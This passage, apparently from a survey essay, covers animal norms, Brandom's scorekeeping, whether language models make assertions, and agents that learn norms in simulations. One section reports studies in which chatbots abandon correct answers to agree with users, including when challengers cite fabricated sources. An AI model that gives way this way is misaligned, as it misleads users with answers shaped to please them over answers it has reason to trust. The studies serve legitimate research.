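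Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues predicted that chimpanzees would watch the infanticide film longer than the others and be more upset by it. The chimpanzees did watch it longer, four times as long as any other film according to The New Daily (2015). But they did not generally scratch, yawn or pace more, which the researchers counted as signs of distress. The team suggests that chimpanzees may notice violations among strangers but react emotionally only to those in their own group. That is possible, but the researchers proposed it after the second prediction failed, and the experiment did not test it.

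They also distinguish three levels of norm. In a *quasi* norm, the bystander reacts to a cue such as an infant's scream. In a *proto* norm, the bystander responds to the whole situation of an individual harming an infant. A *collective* norm requires awareness that the community shares the expectation, which they think is probably unique to humans. The New Daily notes that other films also contained screams, so screaming alone does not explain the result. The researchers favour a proto norm as the explanation.

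However, long looking is weak evidence for this. Primates look longer at what they don't expect, and they can be surprised by an event without thinking it wrong. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, since a monkey hunt must also have been strange to zoo chimpanzees. But chimpanzees may take a special interest in infants in danger. A film of an infant falling from a tree would help to separate these possibilities, because the fall would be as rare and alarming as an attack but wouldn't involve anyone breaking a norm.

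Westra and colleagues add that an animal watching strangers on a screen can't maintain anything socially. Reactions in the wild are more relevant. *Chimpanzee normativity* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) describes reports of bystanders that barked loudly at chimpanzees attacking infants, and of others that intervened or attacked the killers. These reactions leave the attacker worse off. But wild bystanders live with the attacker, and some have infants of their own to protect, so they are more involved than the zoo animals.

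### Newcomers who adopt local habits

Female chimpanzees often move to a new community in adolescence. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, neighbouring communities prefer different tools for cracking nuts, and Lydia Luncz and Christophe Boesch found that immigrants adopt the local preference even if their old method was more efficient. Andrews describes females who gave up wooden hammers for stone ones that were harder to find and worked no better.

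The females' behaviour is puzzling if they care only about nuts, but it does not show that anyone pressured them. A newcomer might reasonably assume that the locals know something she doesn't, and copy them. Psychologists call this *informational* conformity. In *normative* conformity, individuals conform because of how others will treat them. Westra and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what drives the immigrants.

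A case from a zoo comes closer to showing a social reward. The females in one group habitually walked with their arms crossed, which slowed them down. Two new females joined the group, and only one soon took up the walk. Two years later, she seemed better integrated than the other. With only two newcomers, we can't tell whether the group rewarded her for conforming or whether she was more sociable to begin with and picked up the walk because she spent more time with the others.

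An experiment with tokens could distinguish between these explanations. Lydia Hopper and colleagues taught the highest-ranking female in each of two chimpanzee groups to exchange one of two kinds of token for food. One female received carrots, and the other received grapes, which chimpanzees prefer. Most of the lower-ranking animals in the carrot group discovered that they could exchange the other token for grapes, but they kept choosing carrots. Westra and colleagues suggest letting such animals choose both in private and in view of the group. If they switched to grapes when alone, social pressure must have kept them choosing carrots.

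A change in behavior when nobody is watching would be good evidence of a normative regularity, but not of a thought about what one ought to do. People who regard a rule as binding often keep it even when unobserved. An animal that had fully accepted the carrot rule might therefore behave the same whether or not it was watched, and so might one that was acting merely from habit.

Fitzpatrick describes an observation of play that already fits the audience test. Older chimpanzees that play roughly with younger ones use signals, such as facial expressions, to show that they aren't attacking. Jessica Flack and colleagues found that the older ones signalled more often when the younger one's mother was near, but not when their own mother was. They seem to know whose reaction matters, though they may simply be afraid of the younger one's mother.

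### Three possible norms among bonobos

Arias-Vélez (2026), in *Social Norms in Bonobo Societies*, applies Westra's definition to bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Arias-Vélez argues that bonobos show both a pattern of conformity and social maintenance in three domains: aversion to unequal rewards, reactions to interrupted social activities, and coalitions among females.

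Studies conflict on whether animals object to unequal rewards. In an experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys that got cucumber while a partner got a grape for the same task became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. But in 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled studies in which animals could accept or refuse food and found no evidence that animals object to inequality. The following year, Kia Radovanović and colleagues reported that bonobos do respond aversively to unequal rewards. Even if they do, an animal in such an experiment may be protesting because the human handing out the food could have treated it better, whatever its partner received. A protest aimed at an experimenter also does little to show that bonobos hold *one another* to a pattern of sharing.

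Bonobos try to re-engage a partner when a joint activity breaks off, which Tomasello's critics cite as a sign of shared intentionality in apes. But a bonobo whose grooming stops too soon obviously wants it to resume. It would be stronger evidence if bonobos made some parting gesture before ending the activity, and if those who left without one got worse treatment from others.

Female coalitions among bonobos fit the definition most easily. If females jointly attack males who harass them, and males hold back as a result, the attacks maintain a pattern of restraint. Each female benefits from this restraint, and each male has good reason to fear an attack, so the coalitions could establish a normative regularity even if no bonobo ever thought that harassment was wrong.

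### From enforcement to "ought"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) discusses Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat those that don't keep moving. The swarm has a pattern of conformity and a severe penalty for breaking it, so it seems to have a normative regularity. Westra and colleagues accept this, because they think very different mechanisms can sustain norms. But this doesn't show that a cricket thinks its neighbour ought to march. The same caution would apply to computer programs that penalise one another for deviating from a pattern.

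Sceptics about animal norms offer three main explanations of how animals could seem to follow or enforce norms without any thought of "ought". A bystander may intervene because it finds an event unpleasant, as when a high-ranking male breaks up a fight because of the noise, or because it has a personal interest in the outcome. Or an animal may conform because it fears aggression. In Tanzania's Mahale Mountains, chimpanzees attacked and drove out a male who had apparently failed to give submissive grunts to his superiors, and young males who saw this might conform out of fear.

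Many sceptics look for punishment by third parties, who have nothing to gain. Andrews reports that captive chimpanzees did not punish thieves in experiments that gave them the chance. In one study of about 5,500 conflicts, Rudolf von Rohr's group counted 94 impartial interventions, mostly by high-ranking animals. The animals that intervened belonged to the group, though, and may have wanted it to be stable. The clearest case of third-party punishment may be in cleaner wrasse, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. Males chase females that bite the client's mucus instead, but a male whose partner annoys the client risks losing his own meal.

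Andrews replies that chimpanzees may have failed to punish because they feared retaliation or didn't consider the theft wrong. Andrews (2023) also points out in *Humans, the Norm-Breakers* that humans don't always punish violations. If a small child defecates in the street, adults teach the child where to go instead of punishing the child. These are fair reasons not to treat missing punishment as proof that there is no norm, but they also make the hypothesis harder to refute.

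Andrews's reply to the charge of self-interest is weaker. Chimpanzees console others in distress and help them without benefiting themselves, so Andrews argues that we have no more reason to suspect their motives than our own. This behavior may show that a chimpanzee cares about the victim of an attack, but it doesn't show that the chimpanzee thinks the attacker did wrong, since one can feel the same concern for the victim of an accident.

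Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, argues that advocates of animal norms test too few hypotheses. When animal behaviour resembles human behaviour, they infer that the same capacity produces both. Sánchez points out that bees and taxi drivers both navigate, but by different means. Sánchez also objects that Andrews uses different behaviours as evidence for the four capacities, such as border patrols for one and reactions to unequal rewards for another, even though a norm requires all four to work together in a single behaviour.

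The second objection is right, as the case of the immigrant females shows. They distinguish groups, recognise agents and learn a tradition, but nobody has shown that the residents treat the wrong hammer as inappropriate. The general complaint is partly unfair, because both Andrews and Fitzpatrick discuss the failed punishment experiments. Westra and colleagues have since listed many measurable signs of social maintenance, but these are tests for normative regularities. They do not strengthen the inference to "ought", because Westra and colleagues deliberately set the animals' psychology aside.

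Part of the disagreement is about what it takes to think that one ought to do something. Fitzpatrick holds that a chimpanzee could represent a norm implicitly and be guided by it without being able to state it. Jordan Theriault and colleagues require even less. They propose that the human sense of "should" is a felt pull towards doing what others expect, which makes other people easier to predict. If they are right, an animal's discomfort at defying expectations is a simple form of that thought. A Kantian such as Korsgaard would disagree, because she requires the ability to step back and ask whether one should feel that pull.

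### Experiments that could decide

The puppet experiment was convincing because Max did the same thing in both conditions and only the rule's application changed. A similar experiment may be possible with chimpanzees. A group could learn from its own members to trade blue tokens in one room and red tokens in another. Both colors would buy the same food, and nobody else would gain or lose by the choice. Researchers would then watch whether bystanders threaten, block or avoid a groupmate that does something unusual. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

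| Why bystanders react | Blue token in the red room | Blue token in the blue room | Red token in the red room, handed over by foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike blue tokens | Reaction | Reaction | No reaction |
| They lose something themselves | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
| The behaviour surprises them | Reaction | No reaction | Reaction |
| They treat the token rule as a norm | Reaction | No reaction | No reaction |

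Fear of aggression is missing from the table because it mainly explains why an animal obeys a rule, not why a bystander would enforce one. It could explain enforcement if the group also punished bystanders who let violations pass. Westra and colleagues use the term *recursive* normative regularity for a pattern that governs how another pattern is enforced. Researchers could look for one by checking whether animals that don't enforce a rule suffer for it.

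How the offender responds to criticism matters too. In Hart's account, people who accept a rule think it fair to be criticized for breaking it. A chimpanzee that gives way to a stronger critic may only be afraid. But if it changed its token when a much weaker groupmate objected, and did not retaliate, fear would be a poor explanation.

If chimpanzees reacted only to the wrong token and accepted correction from weaker animals, they would have passed a test at least as strict as the one the two-year-olds passed. A sceptic who credited the children with a grasp of norms would then need a reason to deny it to the chimpanzees. If instead bystanders in many groups, including high-ranking animals with little to fear, ignored violations, and animals conformed just as much in private, the better conclusion would be that chimpanzees learn traditions from one another but do not enforce them.

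## Giving and asking for reasons in conversation

People hold one another to rules about what they say, as well as to rules of conduct such as the one about wet umbrellas. Someone who claims that it is raining should be ready to explain why she thinks so, and shouldn't add that the street outside is dry. Brandom holds that having concepts requires taking part in this practice. He calls it *scorekeeping* because each participant in a conversation keeps track of what everyone has claimed and whether they had the right to claim it.

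### How the score changes

Brandom's score has two parts for each speaker. Her *commitments* are what her claims bind her to, and her *entitlements* are the commitments she has a right to. Someone who merely guesses that it is raining has the commitment without the entitlement. In simplified form, scorekeeping works like this:

1. When a speaker makes a claim, listeners add it to her commitments. They normally treat her as entitled to it until somebody gives them a reason for doubt.
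2. They also add what follows from the claim. If she says that it is raining, she is committed to the street's getting wet, even if she hasn't thought about the street.
3. They compare the claim with her other commitments. Two claims are *incompatible* if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other, so she can't be entitled to both.
4. If someone challenges her, she has to justify the claim or withdraw it. She can justify it by giving a reason or by referring to whoever told her.
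5. While she remains entitled to the claim, others can repeat it on her authority and refer any challenge back to her.

A challenger may also have to give reasons. In Brandom's main example of a challenge, the challenger makes a claim incompatible with the first speaker's and may have to justify it. Merely expressing doubt does not cancel a speaker's entitlement to a belief. Otherwise, repeatedly asking "why?" would be enough to cancel anyone's entitlement to any belief.

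Suppose Ruth hears pattering at the window and Sam can see the garden. The table shows Ruth's score as Sam keeps it.

| Move | Ruth's commitments | Those she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth claims that it is raining | Rain | Rain, by default |
| Sam asks how she knows | Rain | Rain, but she owes a reason |
| Ruth mentions the pattering | Rain, pattering | Both |
| Sam points out that a sprinkler is hitting the glass, and Ruth agrees | Rain, pattering, sprinkler | Pattering and sprinkler only |
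| Ruth withdraws her claim about rain | Pattering, sprinkler | Both |

In terms of the score, an overriding defeater such as a dry street is incompatible with Ruth's claim, while an undermining defeater such as the sprinkler only removes her entitlement to it. If she had also read a reliable forecast of rain, she could have cited it and kept her claim.

Sam and Ruth each keep their own score, and the scores can differ. If Sam notices the sprinkler and says nothing, Ruth loses her entitlement on his score but not on hers. Brandom uses this to explain what it means to say that someone *knows* something. For Sam to say that Ruth knows it is raining, he must regard her as committed to the claim and entitled to it, and he must also accept it himself.

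A short program could store this table and apply the rules. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, points to several partial formalisations of the practice, including his own. But updating a table isn't enough to make a program a scorekeeper in Brandom's sense. For him, people have commitments because they treat one another as having them, and the table only describes the result.

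### Why people ask for reasons

According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *argumentative theory of reasoning*, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to deal with one another. They produce reasons to persuade others and justify themselves, and they evaluate other people's reasons to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber doubt that the reasons people give usually guided what they thought or did. In their 2017 book, quoted by Piwek, they write that "most reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations".

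If they are right, people should be easily satisfied with their own arguments and more demanding about other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from others, one of which was their own. Among the participants who didn't notice, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in the other rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong, so they weren't just rejecting arguments because they seemed to come from someone else.

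Discussion should help people reason, because others judge their weak arguments more critically than they do themselves. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card task in 1998. Of those who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

Tomasello thinks people first gave each other reasons in order to make decisions together. Two hunters, for example, might disagree about where to look for antelope. Each would rather go along with the other's choice than hunt alone, so they both benefit from finding the better place. One can point to fresh tracks, which the other can inspect. On this account, a reason is a contribution to a joint decision, and persuading the other hunter is useful only if the tracks are a good guide to where the antelope are.

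The success of Moshman and Geil's groups fits both accounts. A better test varies whether the speakers share a goal. Andreas Domberg, Bahar Köymen and Tomasello did this with pairs of five- and seven-year-olds in *Children's reasoning with peers in cooperative and competitive contexts* (2018). Each child owned one half of a playing field, and the pair argued about which half to put toy animals on. In the competitive version, the children tried to get animals onto their own half and held back arguments they knew in favour of the other side. In the cooperative version, they gave more arguments overall, and more that considered both sides.

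This counts against the idea that children always argue for one side, as lawyers do. It doesn't refute Mercier and Sperber, who can say that speakers adjust their arguments to what they want to achieve. Their theory also requires that listeners benefit from arguments on the whole, because otherwise people would have stopped listening. But cooperation made the children argue more, which Tomasello's account predicts more directly.

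### Children and other animals

Children can judge reasons before they are good at giving them. In *Early sensitivity to arguments* (2014), Mercier, Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément asked children aged three, four and five to choose between two speakers who contradicted each other. At every age, the children preferred a speaker who gave a good argument to one who gave a circular argument. When one speaker gave a circular argument and the other gave none, the four- and five-year-olds favoured the circular argument, but the three-year-olds and a comparison group of adults did not. The older children may have learned that people who say "because" usually give a good reason, and may not always check whether the reason is good.

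Köymen and Tomasello (2018), in *Children's meta-talk in their collaborative decision making with peers*, studied something closer to Brandom's full practice. They put 196 children in pairs of five- or seven-year-olds and gave the partners conflicting information about what an unfamiliar animal needed. One child had first-hand evidence and the other only indirect evidence. Pairs of both ages reliably settled on the better-supported answer. The seven-year-olds in particular talked about the evidence itself, such as how one of them knew.

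In a second study, with 120 children aged three and five, a puppet disagreed with the child and talked about where its information came from. Five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, were more likely to change their minds if their own information was unreliable. So by about five, children can give up a claim because someone has shown them that it rests on unreliable information. A three-year-old who protests when a puppet plays a game wrongly may still be unable to do this.

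Nothing comparable is known in other animals. Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees in Uganda gave more alarm calls at a model snake when their companions seemed unaware of it. Such calls inform companions about the snake, but they don't answer a companion who doubts it is there. O'Madagain and colleagues found that a partner's disagreement doesn't prompt apes to look again, so apes would have little use for asking the partner why.

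### Whether language models keep score

Language models can ask for reasons and give them, so a conversation can test them directly. Each time a model replies, software gives it the conversation so far. The model has to work out from this text who has claimed what and which claims still stand, because it normally has no separate record of them.

In 2024 Piwek informally tested two leading chatbots by asking for the product of two large numbers and then disputing the answer. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the user was plainly wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o said after each challenge that it would recompute. Piwek thought neither responded like a speaker who cares what others make of her claims. A careful person would recompute once, but would eventually stand by the result or ask what was supposed to be wrong with it.

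Piwek also told ChatGPT-4o that he did not have two apples and that he gave one away, then asked how many he had. He counted about three in five answers as correct. This is a poor test of whether a model keeps its claims consistent, because someone who doesn't have two apples might have one or seven.

In a larger study in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions such as "Are you sure?" after the models had answered classification problems. On average, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent. By Brandom's rules this is a mistake, because a challenger who gives no reason hasn't cancelled the model's entitlement to its answer, and the model should justify the answer rather than withdraw it.

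In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues (2025) disputed answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to mathematical and medical questions, sometimes with a bare denial and sometimes with an argument or made-up citations. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenger in 58 per cent of cases, going from wrong to right in 44 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in 15 per cent. The researchers call both kinds of change *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but a good scorekeeper should often give up a wrong answer when challenged.

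The models were most likely to abandon a right answer when the challenge included citations. This is partly to their credit, since a citation can be a reason to change an answer. But the citations were fabricated, and a good scorekeeper would have asked whether the challenger was entitled to them.

Models can also cling to their claims. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, gave them advice from another source, and asked again, sometimes hiding the first answer. Models that could see their first answer were more confident in it and less likely to change it. Yet they also gave far too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. The researchers describe the first tendency as a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. If they are right, models do treat their own claims differently from other text, but how much weight they give those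 claims depends too little on reasons.

The same failure to revise causes trouble in longer conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after later instructions showed the guess was wrong. The study measured task success rather than contradictions, but it suggests that the models were bad at removing old commitments from the score.

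The 2026 experiments on belief revision also found opposite faults. The models in Park's experiment gave up correct answers too readily, while those in Sadhu's held on to wrong ones. The challenge studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates they found are a poor guide to those of the strongest models of late 2026.

A model that wrongly gives way to a user may still have judged the reasons on each side correctly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Post-training on such ratings would reward a model for giving way even when it had the better reasons. People also give way under pressure. Nobody concluded from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s that the participants could not make claims, although about a third of their answers on the crucial trials matched a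 group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the model a transcript of the same dispute between two strangers and asking whether the first speaker had been given a reason to back down. If the model answers no, but backs down when it is challenged in the same way, it can judge whether a speaker has been given a reason but doesn't act on that judgment. If it answers yes, it has misunderstood what a challenge does.

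### Conforming to norms and being bound by them

Even a model that made every move correctly would not satisfy some of Brandom's followers. Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that current models only conform to patterns in language, whereas speakers are bound by norms.

Suppose Ruth has said "It's raining" a hundred times when she heard pattering, and the last time the pattering came from a sprinkler. All hundred cases fit the pattern "say that it's raining when you hear pattering", and ninety-nine fit "say that it's raining when it is". Her behaviour alone doesn't settle which pattern she was supposed to follow, so it doesn't show that she made a mistake. This is a problem for what Brandom calls *regularism*, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly.

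Saying that Ruth consults an explicit rule doesn't help, because she would need a second rule to apply the first, and a third to apply the second. Brandom avoids this regress by explaining mistakes in terms of how people treat one another. Ruth has made a mistake because she and Sam both treat her claim as one she should withdraw when he shows her the sprinkler.

Sambrotta contrasts a child's education with a model's training. Adults who correct a child treat her as having made a claim that she must answer for. Training, including post-training with human ratings, only adjusts a model's statistics. On this view, a model follows norms about which words go together but not norms about what follows from what.

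Sambrotta's last step needs more support, since one could equally say that a brain only adjusts the strength of its connections. Peter Wolfendale, a philosopher who shares Brandom's theory of meaning, argues in *Computation and its Connotations* that a concept is independent of the machinery that implements it. People and machines may estimate weight in different ways, but they are talking about the same thing if they all infer that a heavier object is harder to move, other things being equal. A description of a model's statistics therefore can't prove that it lacks concepts, though this argument doesn't prove that it has them.

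Adults ask a two-year-old why she did something long before she can give a proper answer, and being treated as answerable helps her learn to give one. If this treatment turns children into participants in the exchange of reasons, Sambrotta also has to explain why it could not do the same for a model.

Several philosophers have looked for a middle category between assertion and mere noise. Sambrotta discusses three proposals:

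- **Proxy assertion.** The model speaks for a person or company, which is bound by what it says. Sambrotta objects that in most conversations nobody clearly plays this part.
- **Proto-assertion.** The model partly grasps the norms, like a child learning to talk. Sambrotta replies that it is responding to norms of a different kind, and so isn't part of the way there.
- **Make-believe.** Users treat the output as if someone had asserted it, much as an audience treats the lines of a play.

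Proxy assertion works better in some cases than Sambrotta's objection suggests. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In effect, the tribunal counted the chatbot's claim as one of the airline's own commitments. But when someone asks a general-purpose assistant about the weather, no company has promised to take responsibility for the answer.

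Sambrotta favours the make-believe account and classes a model's outputs as "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but bind nobody. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examines one answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He similarly asks whether the model is giving reasons in Brandom's sense or only producing "reason-shaped prose". A single answer can't settle that, because the difference appears only after somebody challenges the answer.

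### Who can hold whom to account

The argument from asymmetry doesn't depend on how a model works. When Ruth and Sam talk, either can ask the other for a reason and lower the other's score. According to Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, people can do this to a language model, but a model cannot do it to people. Fenoglio gives three conditions that define the asymmetry:

1. Only the person who receives an answer enforces standards of correctness.
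2. Only people are accountable for what happens as a result.
3. The answer counts as a claim, a reason or evidence only if people take it up as one.

Models seem to violate the first condition every day, since they tell users that their sums are wrong or that their essays contradict themselves. Fenoglio can reply that such a correction has force only if the user accepts it, but that reply relies on the third condition rather than the first. It would also apply to Sam's correction, which has no effect on Ruth's behaviour if she ignores him. The difference must be that Ruth would be at fault for ignoring Sam but would wrong nobody by closing a chat window.

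Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could show that a model meets his standard, because the standard concerns the model's place in a practice. To make a commitment, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction by others in the practice, and must bear the consequences of losing her entitlements. More capable models would not change this. Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to research on whether models can report their own internal states, arguing that a model might report them accurately and still not be answerable for the report.

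This makes the argument hard to refute by experiment but also limits what it proves, because a model's position can change without any change in the model. A company could give a model the power to block a payment until an employee answered its objection, and could discipline employees who ignored it. Employees would then be answerable to the model's objections in a limited way. Human auditors also get their authority from the people who appoint them, so the objection that the authority really belongs to the company would apply to them too. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required position.

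Bearing consequences is a harder condition to meet. If users stop trusting a model, its developer loses money, but it is unclear that the model loses anything. Piwek considers this crucial because he thinks speaking requires caring how others assess one's contributions and assessing theirs in return. He leaves researchers to work out what they would have to add to automatic text generation to turn it into speaking.

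Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases a related argument on respect. In outline, it goes:

1. A cooperative speaker takes her partner's aims properly into account and tries to get things right for him. Almotahari calls this *discursive respect*.
2. If one partner in a joint activity has such respect for the other, the other owes respect in return.
3. We do not owe language models this respect.
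4. Therefore, they do not have it for us, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. Making an assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively, so present models cannot assert anything.

Airport announcements seem to be a counterexample to the view that an employee can make assertions but a computer can't, since travellers learn that their flight is delayed in much the same way from either. Almotahari answers that the computer may be more like a reliable clock. People can learn the time from a clock, although it doesn't tell them anything in the sense of giving its word.

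The third premise is the most vulnerable. Anyone who already thinks a model cooperates in the relevant sense will conclude that we *do* owe it some respect. Almotahari therefore needs an independent reason to deny the obligation, and that reason would probably have to concern what the model is like, which was the original question.

### In the game without playing it

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject all these restrictions and argue that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from what a model observably does and infer the rest from the way beliefs, desires and other mental states depend on one another. A follower of Brandom would object to the first step, because "it answered my question" already describes the output as a move in the game of giving and asking for reasons.

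Wolfendale takes a position in between. In his essay *TfE: On Post-Searlean Critiques of LLMs*, as summarised in Doug Belshaw's post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it*", he accepts that current models lack beliefs, intentions and a stable view of the world. But he compares their outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who meant it, yet people can understand it, question it and trace it back to what others have said. Wolfendale therefore counts models as part of the community of language users, but not as full members. He thinks human speakers, unlike current models, can be asked for their reasons and can have their views reshaped by the exchange.

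His other essay explains how someone can use an output that isn't an assertion. When a well-trained parrot says "That's red!", listeners who know that it is reliable may themselves claim that the object is red. Wolfendale calls the parrot's words an option for a move, which becomes a move only when someone adopts it. On this view, if Ruth repeats a language model's statement that it is raining, the commitment is hers, and she can't pass a challenge back to the model as she could to Sam.

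Wolfendale also suggests that language models might lack a distinction between what a sentence *implies* and what it *connotes*, meaning the associations it brings to mind. "Strange" and "queer" often support the same inferences but lead a conversation in different directions. In his view, models learn implications and connotations together, though training on problems with checkable answers may begin to separate them. This could help to explain why made-up citations swayed the models in *SycEval*. Even a made-up citation brings good reasons to mind, and a system that gave too much weight to such associations would be easily swayed.

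Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes *norm-sensitivity* from *norm-responsibility*. A norm-sensitive system adjusts when it breaks a norm. For example, if a user says she meant Paris in Texas, the model starts describing Texas. A norm-responsible speaker also regards the claim as her own, recognises that she was wrong, understands what her reasons are for, and can be held accountable. Leighton holds that current models are norm-sensitive but lack norm-responsibility entirely. As evidence, he notes that a model that has just accepted that Canberra is Australia's capital may repeat its original error in a new conversation.

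A new conversation is an unfair test of a model that can't access the old one, since a person with severe amnesia might also repeat an error. Many assistants can now carry information between conversations, so a fairer test is possible. Leighton says that stored memories alone would not be enough, because the model would have to treat its earlier claims as binding on what it says later. Suppose a model with this kind of memory tells Ruth on Monday that it must have rained, because she heard pattering. On Tuesday, while helping her with a water bill, it learns that the sprinkler was running at the time. A model that treated Monday's claim as its own would withdraw it without being challenged, but one that merely retrieves old text when asked would have no reason to mention it.

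## Learning norms from conduct and sanctions

A newcomer to a group often has to infer its rules from what people do and what happens to those who act differently. Computer scientists have built agents that learn in both ways and come to conform to rules that nobody told them were in force. It is less clear whether these agents have learned that anything *ought* to be done.

### Inferring a rule from examples

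Suppose a lodger sees her landlady rebuke five visitors, each for leaving something wet on the carpet. Two rules would explain this. The narrow rule forbids leaving wet umbrellas, coats, boots or towels on the carpet, so it covers four kinds of act. The wide rule forbids leaving these things there whether wet or dry, so it covers eight.

If visitors break the rule in each possible way equally often, a given offence has a chance of 1 in 4 under the narrow rule and 1 in 8 under the wide one. Each rebuke is therefore twice as likely if the narrow rule is in force, and five rebukes are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. If the lodger began by thinking the two rules equally probable, the narrow rule now has a probability of

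32 / (32 + 1) ≈ 0.97.

Under the wide rule, she would probably have seen someone rebuked over something dry by now.

In 2016 Shaun Nichols and colleagues used this principle to explain how children might learn that it is wrong to *do* certain harmful things without concluding that it is equally wrong to *let* them happen. If nearly all the offences children hear about are things people did, the narrower rule, which forbids only the doing, fits better. Children could then learn the distinction from a few examples, without an innate moral grammar.

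The calculation depends on how the examples arose. If the lodger learns that all the visitors had walked through heavy rain and so had nothing dry to leave on the carpet, the rebukes fit both rules equally well, and the ratio of 32 falls to 1. The rain is an undermining defeater, and a program that assumes its examples are a fair sample cannot respond to it.

### Agents that assume shared norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that make this kind of inference in a simulated world. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five rules. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

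A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules and considers each unlikely. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests within whatever rules they share, so when one passes up apples it could easily have eaten, the newcomer raises the probability of a rule against taking them.

The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions. The comparison somewhat favors the newcomer, because Oldenburg and Tan gave it the list of possible rules and a working model of its world.

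By the end, agents had accepted, on average, 83 per cent of the real rules, but only about a third of the rules they accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped with real ones, but agents also mistook a regularity for a rule. They concluded that they must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because they had never seen anyone do so. They had never seen it because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

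The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, and was only 40 per cent confident that this duty existed. A farmer had to run after a cleaner to pay it, and Oldenburg and Tan think the newcomer often concluded that there was no duty when the duty was just hard to fulfil.

The agents in these experiments obeyed rules without any punishment, because their designers had programmed them to count it as a loss to break any rule they believed to be in force. The experiments therefore help to explain how an agent could discover which rules a group has, but not why it would care about them. Oldenburg and Tan point out that real sanctions provide both evidence that a rule exists and a motive to follow it.

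### A taboo on harmless berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that began with no concept of a norm and learned only from reward. Eight agents at a time move around a small world eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous pink berry, every further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

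Agents can also fire a beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In two of the three conditions, some berries are taboo. In one, only the pink berry is taboo, and in the other a harmless berry is taboo as well. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot, and any agent that hits it with the beam gains a net 15 points.

Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn when the pink berry was taboo, because punishment came sooner than the poison's effects. In the middle of training, groups that also had the pointless second taboo earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, even though each successful punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. The difference was statistically significant in three of the ten training periods, or in two after correction for multiple tests.

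Enforcing a rule and complying with it are different skills. An agent enforces every taboo the same way, by spotting an offender, chasing it and aiming the beam, but to comply it has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo creates more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at enforcement. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents soon learn what to avoid.

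Differences between groups support this account. Among the 15 groups with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker in groups with two taboos and was not statistically significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the pointless taboo tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry, though the pattern was irregular.

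These groups have a normative regularity in Westra's sense, because the agents' reactions to offenders keep others away from the taboo berries. But Köster and colleagues supplied both the list of taboos and the reward for punishing. Also, when an agent avoids pink berries, its behavior merely conforms to the best reason for avoiding them, which is that they are poisonous. Unless the agent has worked out how the poison operates, it cannot tell the useful taboo from the pointless one.

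Agents trained with taboos learned to avoid the taboo berries even when nobody could punish them. The researchers tested this by putting individual agents in a room that was empty except for a single berry. Their avoidance isn't evidence of a conscience, because training had made the agents less likely to approach those berries, and nothing had taught them that being alone made a difference.

### Sanctions as information

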